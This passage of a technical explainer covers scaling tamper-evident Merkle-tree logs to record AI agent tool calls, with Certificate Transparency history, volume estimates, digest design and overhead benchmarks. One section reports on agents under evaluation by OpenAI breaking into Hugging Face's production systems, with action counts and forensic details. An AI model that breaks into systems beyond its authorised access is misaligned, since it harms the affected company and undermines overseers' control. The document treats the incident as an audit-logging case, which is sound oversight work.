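# Scaling verifiable logs to the volume of AI agent actions

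## How a verifiable log works and why early ones strained under load

A verifiable log is an append-only record whose keeper cannot alter or remove an entry, or show different versions to different readers, without risking detection. The best-known examples protect the web. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari accept a website's security certificate only with evidence that it has been submitted to public logs of this kind. According to Cloudflare, a network company that runs some of these logs, they had taken in over 17 billion certificates by 2025. In 2026, several research systems, including *Right to History* (2026) and *NovaFabric* (2026), put the same structure to a new use, recording what AI agents do.

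*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model plus the software that runs it in a loop of planning the next step, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. The agent usually acts through a tool call, which is a request to other software, for example to search a database or send a payment. Many tool calls use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools, which carries them as short messages containing the tool's name and arguments. The project's blog reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When one company runs the agent and another runs the tool or agent that answers, the request is an inter-agent call.

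When one organisation's agent calls another's, ordinary logs are weak evidence of what happened because each organisation can edit its own. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders parts from a supplier's sales agent and the companies later disagree about the quantity, neither company's log can settle the dispute. Signing the logs solves only part of the problem. In the design of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the organisation that receives a request writes every allowed action into its own signed log. The log records which agent asked, which model acted, when, with what tool, and a short fingerprint of the arguments. The sender cannot deny a logged action, as long as nobody has stolen the receiver's key. But the receiver holds both the key and the log, and the two organisations share only public keys. The receiver could later write and sign a different history, and the sender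 would have no earlier copy to compare it with.

A verifiable log closes that gap, but it protects only the actions entered in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for tool-using agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It guarantees the integrity of the events that reach the recorder, but not that every event reaches it.

### From a chain of hashes to a tree

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any size into a short fixed-length value (32 bytes for the common SHA-256). Nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same output, so publishing a file's hash commits the publisher to the file's exact content. One hash can commit to any amount of data, but as Cox (2019) notes in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, a reader who wants to check it has to hash all of that data again.

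The oldest way to extend this to a growing record is a hash chain, which *NovaFabric* traces back to the time-stamping work of Haber and Stornetta. The keeper hashes each new entry together with the previous hash, so a change to any entry changes every hash that follows. This makes tampering visible, but checking is slow. To confirm that the newest hash covers an old entry, a reader must recompute every link in between. For the first entry in a chain of a billion, that means fetching about a billion hashes, or 32 GB.

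A Merkle tree shortens the path. For eight entries, e0 to e7, the keeper hashes each entry to get h0 to h7, then hashes neighbouring pairs to get four new hashes, pairs of those to get two, and the final two together to get a single root.

```
                root
            /           \
      h0123               h4567
     /     \             /     \
  h01       h23       h45       h67
 /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
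h0   h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7
```

The root commits to every entry and to their order. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), also known as RFC 6962, is the specification of the web's first logs. It requires the keeper to put a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of inner hashes as an entry. It also defines the tree for any number of entries, not only powers of two.

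Now suppose that a reader holds the root and wants to know whether e5 is in the log. The server sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. With these the reader can climb the tree:

1. Hash e5 to get h5.
2. Hash h4 with h5 to get h45.
3. Hash h45 with h67 to get h4567.
4. Hash h0123 with h4567, and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, e5 is in the log at that position. Producing a false match would require breaking the hash function.

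A consistency proof lets a reader check that the log's keeper hasn't changed any entries since the reader last looked. If the reader saved the root h0123 when the log held four entries, and the log now holds eight, the server sends one hash, h4567. The reader hashes h0123 and h4567 together, and the result equals the new root only if the first four entries are unchanged. Sizes that are not powers of two can require a few more hashes. From six entries to eight, the server sends h0123, h45 and h67. The reader combines h0123 and h45 to rebuild the old root, then uses all three to rebuild the new one.

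Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and so one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of a billion entries, roughly 2 to the power of 30, needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, where the hash chain needed up to 32 GB. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Real proofs can carry some extra data. *Right to History* cites an earlier tree design by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof took 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. By Cox's count, each new entry adds on average just under two hashes to what the keeper stores.

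### Checkpoints, split views, witnesses and monitors

A tree alone does not stop a log's operator from changing an old entry, rebuilding the tree and presenting the new root as the only one there has ever been. Outsiders can detect the change only if one of them holds an earlier root, so operators publish checkpoints, which are signed statements of the log's current size and root hash (the certificate specifications call them signed tree heads). Because checkpoints are signed, an operator who has issued two incompatible ones can disown them only, as Cox notes, by claiming that an intruder had taken over the whole system. The operator can still change an action's record unnoticed until the first outside commitment covers it, an interval called the compromise window.

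A dishonest operator can still show different checkpoints to different readers, because a consistency proof only links checkpoints that one reader has seen. In such a split view, the manufacturer might see a log in which its agent ordered 1,000 parts while the supplier's auditor sees one with 10,000, and each version is consistent with its own earlier checkpoints. The operator must then maintain both versions indefinitely, and a single comparison between the two readers would expose the deception. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues expected readers to "gossip", or exchange checkpoints, to make this comparison, but left the method to a separate document. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), the 2021 revision by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, still does not define a method and states that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until one is defined.

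The usual solution now is a witness, an independent party that keeps the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the log issues a new checkpoint, the witness requires a consistency proof between the two and adds its own signature, called a cosignature, only if the proof holds. The witness doesn't need to read any entries, so even for a log of a billion entries it handles only about a kilobyte of proof per checkpoint. Readers require a quorum, a minimum number of cosignatures from a named set of witnesses. If enough of those witnesses are honest, the operator cannot get a quorum to cosign a second, conflicting history. *NovaFabric* credits Syta and colleagues with supplying this mechanism, which the certificate specification lacked, and adopts it for its own log of agent sessions.

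A consistent log can still contain entries that should not be there, so a monitor reads the entries to find them. A website owner looks for certificates that nobody at the company requested, and a firm with agents would look for calls that somebody else made in its name. In the routine Laurie and colleagues describe, the monitor fetches a checkpoint, verifies the signature, downloads every entry, rebuilds the tree and compares roots. It then waits for the next checkpoint and does the same with the new entries. Unlike a witness's work, a monitor's work grows in step with the log, which became one source of trouble for the first logs.

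### The first Certificate Transparency logs

In 2011 attackers hacked DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (a company that vouches for the identity of websites), forged a certificate for Google's domains and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Cloudflare explains that any authority a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless or compromised authority endangers every site. A team at Google responded in 2013 with Certificate Transparency (CT), a scheme to log certificates in public so that site owners could find forgeries.

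The scheme was designed not to slow down the issuing of certificates. When an authority submits a certificate, the log's server replies at once with a signed promise (a signed certificate timestamp) to add it to the tree within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. The website shows that promise to browsers, and the log's operator can add the certificate to the tree later. The specification gave no figure for the delay, but Apple and Chrome both cap it at 24 hours for logs of this design.

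So the promise saved time but left a period in which nobody could check the certificate. The 2013 specification put the longest such period at one merge delay. Laurie and colleagues doubled that figure in the revision, because a server may answer with a checkpoint that is already one merge delay old. With a 24-hour limit on the merge delay, the worst case is therefore 48 hours. That may be tolerable for a certificate that lasts months, but an agent that makes one call a second makes 172,800 calls in that time.

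### Where the design strained

The design dates from 2013, and *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total that year. The strain on each log came from the work that each read request required. The request rates themselves sound manageable. Cloudflare reported about 70 submission requests and 380 read requests a second for its Nimbus2025 log.

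Under the original interface, the server builds every proof on request by working out which hashes the reader needs, fetching them from storage and sending them, as transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* describes. Busy websites normally handle heavy reading with caches, which store recent responses and reuse them, but proofs rarely repeat. In a log of 1,000 entries, the proof for entry 5 differs from the proof for entry 6, and it changes when the log reaches 1,001 entries, even though all these proofs share most of their hashes. Cox counts roughly N²/2 possible proofs in a log of N entries, but only 2N individual hashes. Responses to requests for the entries themselves are also hard to cache, because readers can ask for any range.

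Most requests therefore went to a database. Cloudflare puts these databases at 5 to 10 TB, with tens of millions of requests a day. Aas reports 7 to 10 TB for each of Let's Encrypt's logs, even after the organisation had split them into six-month portions. He also reports a yearly cloud bill approaching seven figures. One of the organisation's test logs failed when it reached a 16 TiB limit in the database software MySQL. The expense and difficulty had left only six organisations running CT logs.

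Readers who tried to download whole logs overloaded the databases, so operators imposed rate limits, and monitors fell behind. In April 2025, Stradling (2025) reported in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* that crt.sh, a public monitor, had a backlog of about 90 million entries on a single log. Bas Westerbaan replied that his monitor had a backlog of about 100 million on the same log. It was taking in about 70 entries a second but needed about 120 to keep up, so it fell behind by more than 4 million entries a day. Other monitors spread their requests over several internet addresses to avoid the limits, which Westerbaan thought was unacceptable to ask of anyone. A log in that state still has valid signatures and sound proofs, but a forged certificate can go unnoticed in the unread part for weeks.

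The problem continued after that episode. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, announced that the certificate authority DigiCert would switch off a batch of old logs. Filippo Valsorda, who had proposed the successor design in 2023, then asked the company to archive the newest ones first. He estimated that copying a single log from outside would take 4 million requests, or a month and a half at one request a second. DigiCert instead postponed the shutdown of those logs and raised the rate limit, which had been the obstacle, so that he could download them himself. He copied two of them within five days.

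Writes to the logs also failed, with worse consequences because the signed promises were already in circulation. If an operator accepts certificates faster than it merges them into the tree, the queue can take longer to clear than the deadline allows. The operator can throttle or refuse submissions, but this counts against the 99% uptime that browser makers require. Hadfield (2016) reported in *Google Aviator incident under investigation* that an unusually large backlog increased the delay of Google's own Aviator log from its usual 1.5 hours or so to 26.2 hours over three days.

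Sabre2025h1, a log run by the certificate authority Sectigo, repeatedly missed its deadline for adding certificates. Ayer (2024), in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, showed a checkpoint dated about 28 hours after one of the entries it covered. Four months later DeBlasio (2025), writing for the Chrome team in *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations*, reported evidence of several hundred overdue certificates. Sectigo blocked new submissions for about two days while the queue emptied, and named the log's slow MySQL/MariaDB database as the root cause. The log missed its deadline again in late March 2025. Other operators also had trouble. In the discussion that Stradling had opened, DeBlasio counted six operators with heavily loaded logs, four of which were below the required uptime.

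The web has since largely moved to a design without server-built proofs or a long merge delay. The operator holds each submission for about a second, until it is in the tree, and publishes the tree as static files called tiles, from which readers assemble their own proofs. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the merge delay of these logs to one minute. In November 2025, DeBlasio proposed in *Discussion* that Chrome stop requiring a promise from an old-style log for each certificate, citing the fast adoption of the new kind. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only the new kind in operation.

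This change left the hashing and the proofs intact but broke the infrastructure around them, and agents would add load to that infrastructure in four places. The number of entries per second depends on how much agents do and how much of it their operators choose to log. The bytes stored depend on whether an entry holds a whole event or only its digest, a hash that stands in for it. The delay before an entry is protected depends on how often the log's operator signs a checkpoint and how long the witnesses take. Finally, monitors must read entries at least as fast as the log adds them. Improving one of these often worsens another. A log operator who signs less often does less work but leaves entries unprotected for longer, and one who stores only digests saves space but gives monitors less to inspect.

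## Estimating how many agent actions there are to log

The number of entries a log must take each second depends first on what counts as an action. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of asking ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting. The assistant may need to check a calendar, find recent Slack messages and related emails, and read documents in Google Drive. That is one user request and at least four tool calls. If the model makes four calls one at a time, it runs five times, once to choose each call and once to write the answer. If other companies run all four services, the tool calls are also inter-agent calls, and each can leave two records, one with the caller and one with the service. The same work therefore counts as one, four, five or eight actions, or as 13 if the logs hold the model calls and both sides' records of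 the tool calls.

### Choosing the unit

Real traffic shows how much the choice matters. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers a week of activity in June 2026 by 3.2 million users in the United States of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The rates below are the paper's totals divided by the 604,800 seconds in a week.

| What counts as one action | Total in the week | Average per second |
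|---|---|---|
| Session (a whole conversation) | 13.5 million | 22 |
| User's request | 95.1 million | 157 |
| Model call | 760.5 million | 1,257 |
| Tool call | 774.7 million | 1,281 |
| Model calls and tool calls together | 1,535.2 million | 2,538 |

A coding agent makes almost equal numbers of model calls and tool calls because its loop alternates between the two. The ratio is different for other products. On OpenRouter, 46% of responses from one family of leading models ended in a tool call, according to SaaStr's report of a talk by the company's chief operating officer, Chris Clark.

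The word "session" means different things in different datasets. Liu and colleagues use it for a conversation that may contain many requests, and they report an average of 43.6 tool calls per session. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a single run of an agent and reports an average of 45.6. These similar averages don't confirm each other, because a single run is closer to what Liu and colleagues call a turn, which averages only 7.6 tool calls. The nearest equivalent of a conversation in *AgentLogs* is a task, which averages about 78. *SWE-chat*, a collection of 6,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, averages about 59 per conversation. Anyone who multiplies a number of sessions by a published average has to check which kind of session the average describes.

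The tool call is the most useful base unit because it is where an agent reads or changes something outside the model. Each call counts once, however many parties record it. Logging model calls as well can roughly double the count for a coding agent. If two operators each log their side of an inter-agent call, it produces two entries, or four if each logs the request and response separately.

### Measured counts and their limits

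AgentLogs is the most detailed public source. GitHub runs some coding agents on its own servers and makes their logs public when the project is public. Richards and colleagues searched a list of about two million public repositories with at least ten stars, found agent tasks in 40,565 of them, and downloaded the sessions whether or not the agent had succeeded. The dataset covers 11 May 2025 to 29 September 2026 and contains 635,886 sessions and 28,487,431 tool calls. Excluding sessions with an empty log, the average is 45.6 tool calls per session.

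The 28 million tool calls over those 507 days average about 0.65 per second. Activity peaked at around 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026, excluding a short spike that the researchers attribute to a quirk in how GitHub recorded review requests. At the average number of calls per session, that peak is only 1.6 calls per second. By September, activity on these repositories had fallen to about 840 sessions a day, while other measures of agent use were rising steeply. The dataset leaves out private repositories and agents on developers' own machines, and GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs. It is therefore good evidence about what a coding agent does in a session, but not about how many agents there are.

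It also gives a first indication of how few calls may go from one company to another. File operations make up 39.9% of the tool calls, shell commands 37.4%, and setup and progress calls 14.2%. Operations on GitHub itself, such as posting a comment, account for another 3.8%, but GitHub runs both the agent and the service. A shell command can also contact another company's server, for example to install a package, so the share of inter-agent calls can't be determined from tool names alone. That share is probably small for coding agents, but it could be close to 100% for an assistant that works through a user's calendar and email.

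The rate in the Copilot data is about 2,000 times higher than the rate in AgentLogs. The true rate is higher still, because Liu and colleagues worked from a sample, but they did not publish the sampling rate, so the size of the difference is unknown. Traffic also follows the working day, with peaks of four to five times the baseline, and a log has to keep up with those peaks to avoid the backlogs that certificate logs had. The median session has 13 tool calls, less than a third of the mean, so an estimate based on the median session would be far too low. Turns in which tools fail are among the busiest. In about 9% of turns the agent goes through repeated failures and retries, and such a turn typically has 36 model calls and 34 rounds of tool calls.

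Microsoft's office products produce similar volumes. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari et al., 2026) reports 104 million model calls in 24 hours of the company's Enterprise Chat, or about 1,200 per second. Microsoft's Deep Research agent made 17 million in eight days, about 25 per second. Deep Research is much more autonomous, with 9.4 model calls per user request against 2.5 for the chat, but far more people use the chat. Only 75 million of the chat calls carried a valid session identifier. A log could prove that the other 29 million happened, but an investigator would need another way to link them to a conversation.

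For calls between companies, the closest public figures are for the Model Context Protocol, which companies often use to open their services to other people's agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports the protocol, reported that ChatGPT users' calls through it reached 98 times their January level by August 2026 and more than doubled in August alone. Growth of 98-fold in seven months means doubling roughly every month. The foundation did not give the January figure, so the ratio can't be converted into calls per second. One of its few absolute numbers is for Resend, an email service, which passed a million calls in a month, or about 0.4 per second.

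An operator could shorten the log by recording only the calls that change something, but how much this would save is uncertain. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 tools, found that tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. However, the study measured use by downloads, and a tool downloaded once may be called a million times or never. In the Copilot data, which count actual calls, about half of the calls only read files, search or look up information.

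### A rough estimate for the world

None of these counts covers more than a few products. OpenRouter's data is broader because the company passes developers' requests to models from about 70 providers, and it publishes how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) it handles. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, 76% of them through agentic keys. A key is the credential that identifies a customer's application. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) explains that the company labels each key every month as agentic, human or mixed, using signals such as how often it calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Because the label applies to the whole key, the 76% includes some human traffic and misses some agent traffic.

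The calculation needs two more numbers:

```
world requests per second =
    agentic tokens per second
    / tokens per request
    / OpenRouter's share of world use
```

For the first line, 76% of 790 trillion tokens is 600 trillion, or about 224 million per second over the 31 days of October. OpenRouter's agents made 22,400 requests per second if each request used 10,000 tokens, or 4,480 if each used 50,000.

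The higher figure fits the evidence better. The median Copilot model call has a prompt of 68,000 tokens. In Deep Research, Arya and colleagues found a median of about 10,000 tokens only on the first call of a session, rising to 68,000 by the thirtieth. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' use of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and its totals give an average of about 154,000 input tokens per model call.

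Token counts are so large because an agent resends its whole context at every step, including the files it has read and the results of earlier calls. OpenRouter reports that in September just under 90% of agentic tokens were repeated text that the provider had already processed and stored. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, slightly more than the average growth in TraceLab. Ten calls then use 190,000 tokens in total, but a hundred calls use 10.9 million, or 57 times as many. Agents limit this growth by summarising old context when it gets too long, but token volume can still rise much faster than the number of actions to log. OpenRouter's token volume in October was nearly 25 times January's, and the number of agent actions may well have grown by less.

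OpenRouter's share of world use is the least certain number. Clark put it at roughly 1% in June 2026, when OpenRouter expected to process about 28 trillion tokens in a week. SaaStr's report does not explain how Clark arrived at that figure. By October the weekly average was 178 trillion, or 6.4 times as much. The share is still roughly 1% if the rest of the world grew at the same pace, but it is now about 6.4% if total world use did not grow at all. In that case, every estimate that relies on the share falls by a factor of 6.4.

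| Tokens per request | OpenRouter's agentic requests per second | World, if the share is 1% | World, if the share is 6.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22,400 | 2,240,000 | 350,000 |
| 50,000 | 4,480 | 448,000 | 70,000 |
| 154,000 | 1,460 | 146,000 | 23,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 100, from 23,000 to 2.2 million requests per second. The highest is doubtful because it assumes an average of 10,000 tokens per request, which agents exceed after their first few steps. The lowest looks too low because Copilot's US sample and Microsoft's Enterprise Chat together already made about 2,500 model calls per second in the summer, and it would be surprising if two products from one company made up a tenth of the world's total. The middle row, 70,000 to 450,000, is the most plausible.

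An older comparison puts a rough upper limit on OpenRouter's share in late 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reported that OpenRouter was processing just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025, while OpenAI's service for developers alone had averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October. Even if those two had been the whole market, OpenRouter's share would have been only about 10%. The comparison doesn't show whether the share is now 1% or 6.4%.

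The estimate also assumes that the rest of the world uses agents as heavily as OpenRouter's customers do. Those customers are mostly developers, so the estimate is probably too high. It also assumes that one model request leads to about one tool call. This is reasonable for coding agents, which made 1.02 tool calls per model call in the Copilot data and 1.2 in TraceLab. The estimate will soon be out of date. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reported a 39% rise in paid tokens in the latest four-week comparison, up to mid-November.

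### The Hugging Face intrusion

A small number of actions can matter more than billions of routine ones. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker action log of more than 17,000 events. Fortune (2026) reported a later figure of 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks these down over five days, with 3,779 actions on 9 July, a peak of 7,677 on 11 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

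This is a very small volume for a log, averaging one action every 25 seconds, or one every 11 seconds on the busiest day. The Copilot sample produces the same number of tool calls in 14 seconds. But Help Net Security's *Halo-record* calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read them all. Hugging Face instead gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. It says this took hours rather than the usual days.

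The company also could not have saved effort by keeping only the successful actions. Most of the actions failed, Fortune reports, but together they gradually led the agents to a way through. The details of each call mattered too. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical account, noted that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud systems had a setting that made it a simulation. A log with only the names of the commands would have made it look as if the agent was really trying to destroy things.

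The count of 17,600 is probably incomplete. Brian Kuan, who wrote the logging tool that Help Net Security was covering, pointed out that by Hugging Face's own account only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved. OpenAI, which ran the agents, dates the compromise to 11–13 July but did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. Anyone able to edit the records would have had most of a week to do so. A verifiable log of these events would have needed very little capacity, but it would have had to receive and commit to them promptly.

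### Three reference workloads

There is no definitive measurement of the total, so the resources needed for logging are easier to compare at three fixed rates. These rates are assumed round numbers, a factor of 100 apart, with each call counted once.

| Assumed workload | Tool calls per second | Tool calls per day | Equivalent in agents working nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 100 | 8.64 million | about 550 |
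| One large platform | 10,000 | 864 million | about 55,000 |
| A whole economy | 1,000,000 | 86.4 billion | about 5.5 million |

The last column assumes that an agent works one step at a time and makes a tool call about every 5.5 seconds. That is the sum of the median times in the Copilot data, 5.3 seconds for a model call and 0.17 seconds for a tool call. Slow tools such as software builds would raise the number of agents needed.

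Copilot users in the sample averaged 242 tool calls each in the week. At that pace, a firm using assistants that wait for people would need 250,000 users to reach 100 calls per second. A few hundred agents running unattended could reach the same rate, which exceeds the roughly 70 submissions per second that Cloudflare reported for one of its certificate logs.

The platform workload is about eight times the average rate in the Copilot sample, which leaves room for traffic outside the sample and for daytime peaks. The economy workload is above the most plausible range for the whole world in October 2026, but at current growth rates it may not stay above actual volume for long. Calls through the Model Context Protocol from ChatGPT users grew about a hundredfold between January and August, as large an increase as from the firm workload to the platform workload, or from the platform workload to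 the economy workload.

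## Choosing between full events and digests as log entries

The number of bytes each call adds to a log depends on what the operator records. The operator can log the full event, with the tool's inputs and results, or a short record of the tool, the time and the agent with a digest of the event, or the digest alone. An operator that logs digests also needs separate storage for the full events, called a payload store.

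Full events take much more space than digests. In the TraceLab recordings of coding agents, each step added a little under 2,000 tokens of new text, or about 8 KB at roughly four bytes per token. The records in *Agent Flight Recorder* take about 500 bytes each, and a SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes.

| | Full event | Record with a digest | Bare digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an entry | about 8 KB | about 500 bytes | 32 bytes |
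| Added per day at 10,000 calls a second | 6.9 TB | 440 GB | 28 GB |
| What a reader can check from the log alone | The whole action as logged | Which agent used which tool, when and in what order | That something was logged, and where |
| What the log gives away | Everything | Who did what kind of thing, and when | How many events there were, and when |
| What must survive outside the log | Nothing | The event and its salt (explained below) | The event, its salt and a note of which entry it belongs to |

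Bare digests save less than the table suggests. The Merkle tree adds just under two hashes per entry, or about 64 bytes, so the comparison is roughly 96 bytes against 560. Logs that accept signed statements add more, because each digest comes with a signature (usually 64 bytes) and the submitter's name. Total storage does not fall either, because the payload store still holds the 8 KB. Bare digests shrink only the data that the log has to serve, monitors have to download and nobody can delete.

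Bare digests also make a monitor much less useful. A firm that keeps its own events can check that each one has an entry, but it can't find a call that somebody else made in its name, because the entry for a forged call looks like any other 32-byte digest. If the log holds records instead, the firm can at least search them for its agents' names.

### Logging a digest step by step

*Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) describes a method for hiding single fields of a record. The same method works for a whole event. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

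Suppose that the manufacturer's agent orders 1,000 parts, and the supplier wants to log the order without showing it to the log's other readers.

1. The supplier's software writes the event in one canonical form. JSON, the usual text format for tool calls, allows the same fields in any order and with any spacing, and each variant has a different hash. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme fixes both.
2. The software generates a salt, 16 random bytes that it uses for this event only, and adds it to the event.
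3. It hashes the salt and the event together with SHA-256.
4. It submits the resulting 32-byte digest to the log.
5. It saves the event and the salt in the payload store, with the entry's position in the log.
6. If a dispute arises, the supplier gives an auditor the event, the salt and an inclusion proof. The auditor recomputes the digest, compares it with the logged one and checks the proof against a checkpoint.

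The two companies' software must serialise an order into the same canonical form before hashing it. Otherwise the digests won't match, and either company can accuse the other of changing the terms. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) therefore treats inconsistent serialisation as a security problem. The rules for the canonical form can also change. Mih's June 2026 format for agent records removed empty fields before hashing, but the August version, *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), keeps them, so an auditor has to know which rule produced a digest before recomputing it.

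When the supplier applies the method to single fields, it can show a regulator the whole record and a business partner only the outcome. A salted digest replaces each hidden field. Mih recommends adding at least one decoy, a random value that looks like a digest, so that readers can't count the hidden fields. Some fields have to stay visible, including the time and the decision.

### What digests still reveal

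A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the log. If a competitor knows the format of the supplier's orders and the part number, and assumes a quantity of at most 100,000, there are only 100,000 possible events. A laptop can hash all of them in under a second to find the one that matches.

This weakness affects published proposals. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, requires payment records to include at least one redaction receipt, which replaces a sensitive value with its unsalted SHA-256 hash. If the value is a 16-digit card number, the first eight digits can identify the bank and the last is a check digit, so a reader who knows the bank has only 10 million numbers to try. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, also uses unsalted hashes and states that nobody can recover the original data from them. That is true for a long,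 unpredictable document but not for a card number or an approval.

A secret 16-byte salt prevents this guessing, because trying all 2^128 possible salts for a single candidate event would take about 10 billion billion years at a trillion hashes a second. Each digest needs a new salt. Mih suggests one salt per customer for some fields, but then equal values produce equal digests, and an auditor who learns the salt from one disclosure can guess the customer's other values. Mih requires operators to leave user and session identifiers out of the record entirely, even as digests.

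Salting doesn't hide when entries arrive or how many there are. Emirdag's records keep the agent's name, the time and a sequence number outside the main content, and Emirdag acknowledges that these fields reveal how active an agent is. A competitor could notice that a purchasing agent's calls had tripled a month before a product launch. Mih adds that readers can reconstruct a company's client list when a log names both sides of each call. An operator can hide the pattern of activity by submitting one batch root at regular intervals instead of an entry per event.

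### The Agent Flight Recorder

The most detailed overhead measurements for logging records that contain digests come from *Agent Flight Recorder*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Vienna University of Economics and Business. The paper's recorder splits each event into a payload and a record. The payload holds the proposed tool call, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also lists the sources the agent had read, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid logging it. The record holds an event number, the tool's name, the time, the recorder's identity, a hash of the payload and a hash of the previous record.

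The recorder builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 records and hashes its root together with the previous batch's root. It publishes the result as the outside commitment on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Only the 32-byte root and a reference to the previous one go onto the blockchain, so the public sees none of the records.

The recorder encrypts each payload with a separate key so that events can be disclosed individually. It derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. An operator can therefore disclose three events out of a thousand by handing over three keys. An auditor who obtains a batch key, for example by subpoena, can open everything in that batch. The record contains a hash of the unencrypted payload, and the paper describes no salt, so anyone who holds a record can test guesses about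 a predictable payload without a key.

The researchers measured five configurations, each adding one layer to the last, on 10,000 synthetic events.

| Configuration | Median time per event (microseconds) | 99th percentile (microseconds) | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 | 30.7 | 272 |
| Structured events in a compact binary format | 6.0 | 10.0 | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 | 76.8 | 477 |
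| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 4,068 | 512 |
| With blockchain publication | 47.6 | 30,021 | 512 |

Recording an event takes a median of about 48 microseconds in total, and plain JSON logging alone takes 20. The total is only about 0.03% of the 0.17 seconds that a typical tool call took in the Copilot data.

The median doesn't reflect the slowest events, though. Every hundredth event closes a batch and requires a blockchain transaction, which takes about 30 milliseconds to prepare. This raises the average time per event to roughly 350 microseconds, so one recorder could handle about 2,900 events a second rather than the 21,000 calculated from the median. A production system could prepare the transactions in the background, and different agents can have their own recorders.

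Batch size determines the compromise window. The researchers calculated this window for an agent that makes one call a second. They also calculated the cost of publishing 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Events per batch | Compromise window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
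| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These windows exclude the time the network takes to accept a transaction. They also depend on how often the agent makes calls. A batch of 100 fills in one second at 100 calls a second, but at one call an hour, the first call would go unprotected for four days unless the recorder also closed batches on a timer.

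In tests with deliberate tampering, the hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed tampering with the last event, because no later event follows to expose the change. The Merkle trees detected this too, but only publication exposed a split view.

In a test of how well investigators could search the logs, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. But the policy checks are in the payload, so an investigator who has only the records can't run that search.

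These results are weak evidence of how a system would perform under real load. The workload was mostly synthetic, the tests ran on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, and the check against real agents used five coding traces with 38 events in total. The synthetic events were also small, at 272 bytes in plain JSON, so the 512-byte figure can't be used to estimate the size of a payload store. The tests included no alternative to the blockchain, such as a log with witnesses.

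### Which actions the 2026 drafts would log

Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose formats for agent records. They are works in progress that anyone can submit, and none is a standard. Many build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF architecture for logs of signed statements. The drafts differ on which actions should get an entry and how much of each action to log.

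In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) choose to log full events. Their format holds user messages, model answers, tool inputs and outputs and, where available, the model's reasoning. A reader can replay the whole session, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that messages and tool results may contain personal data.

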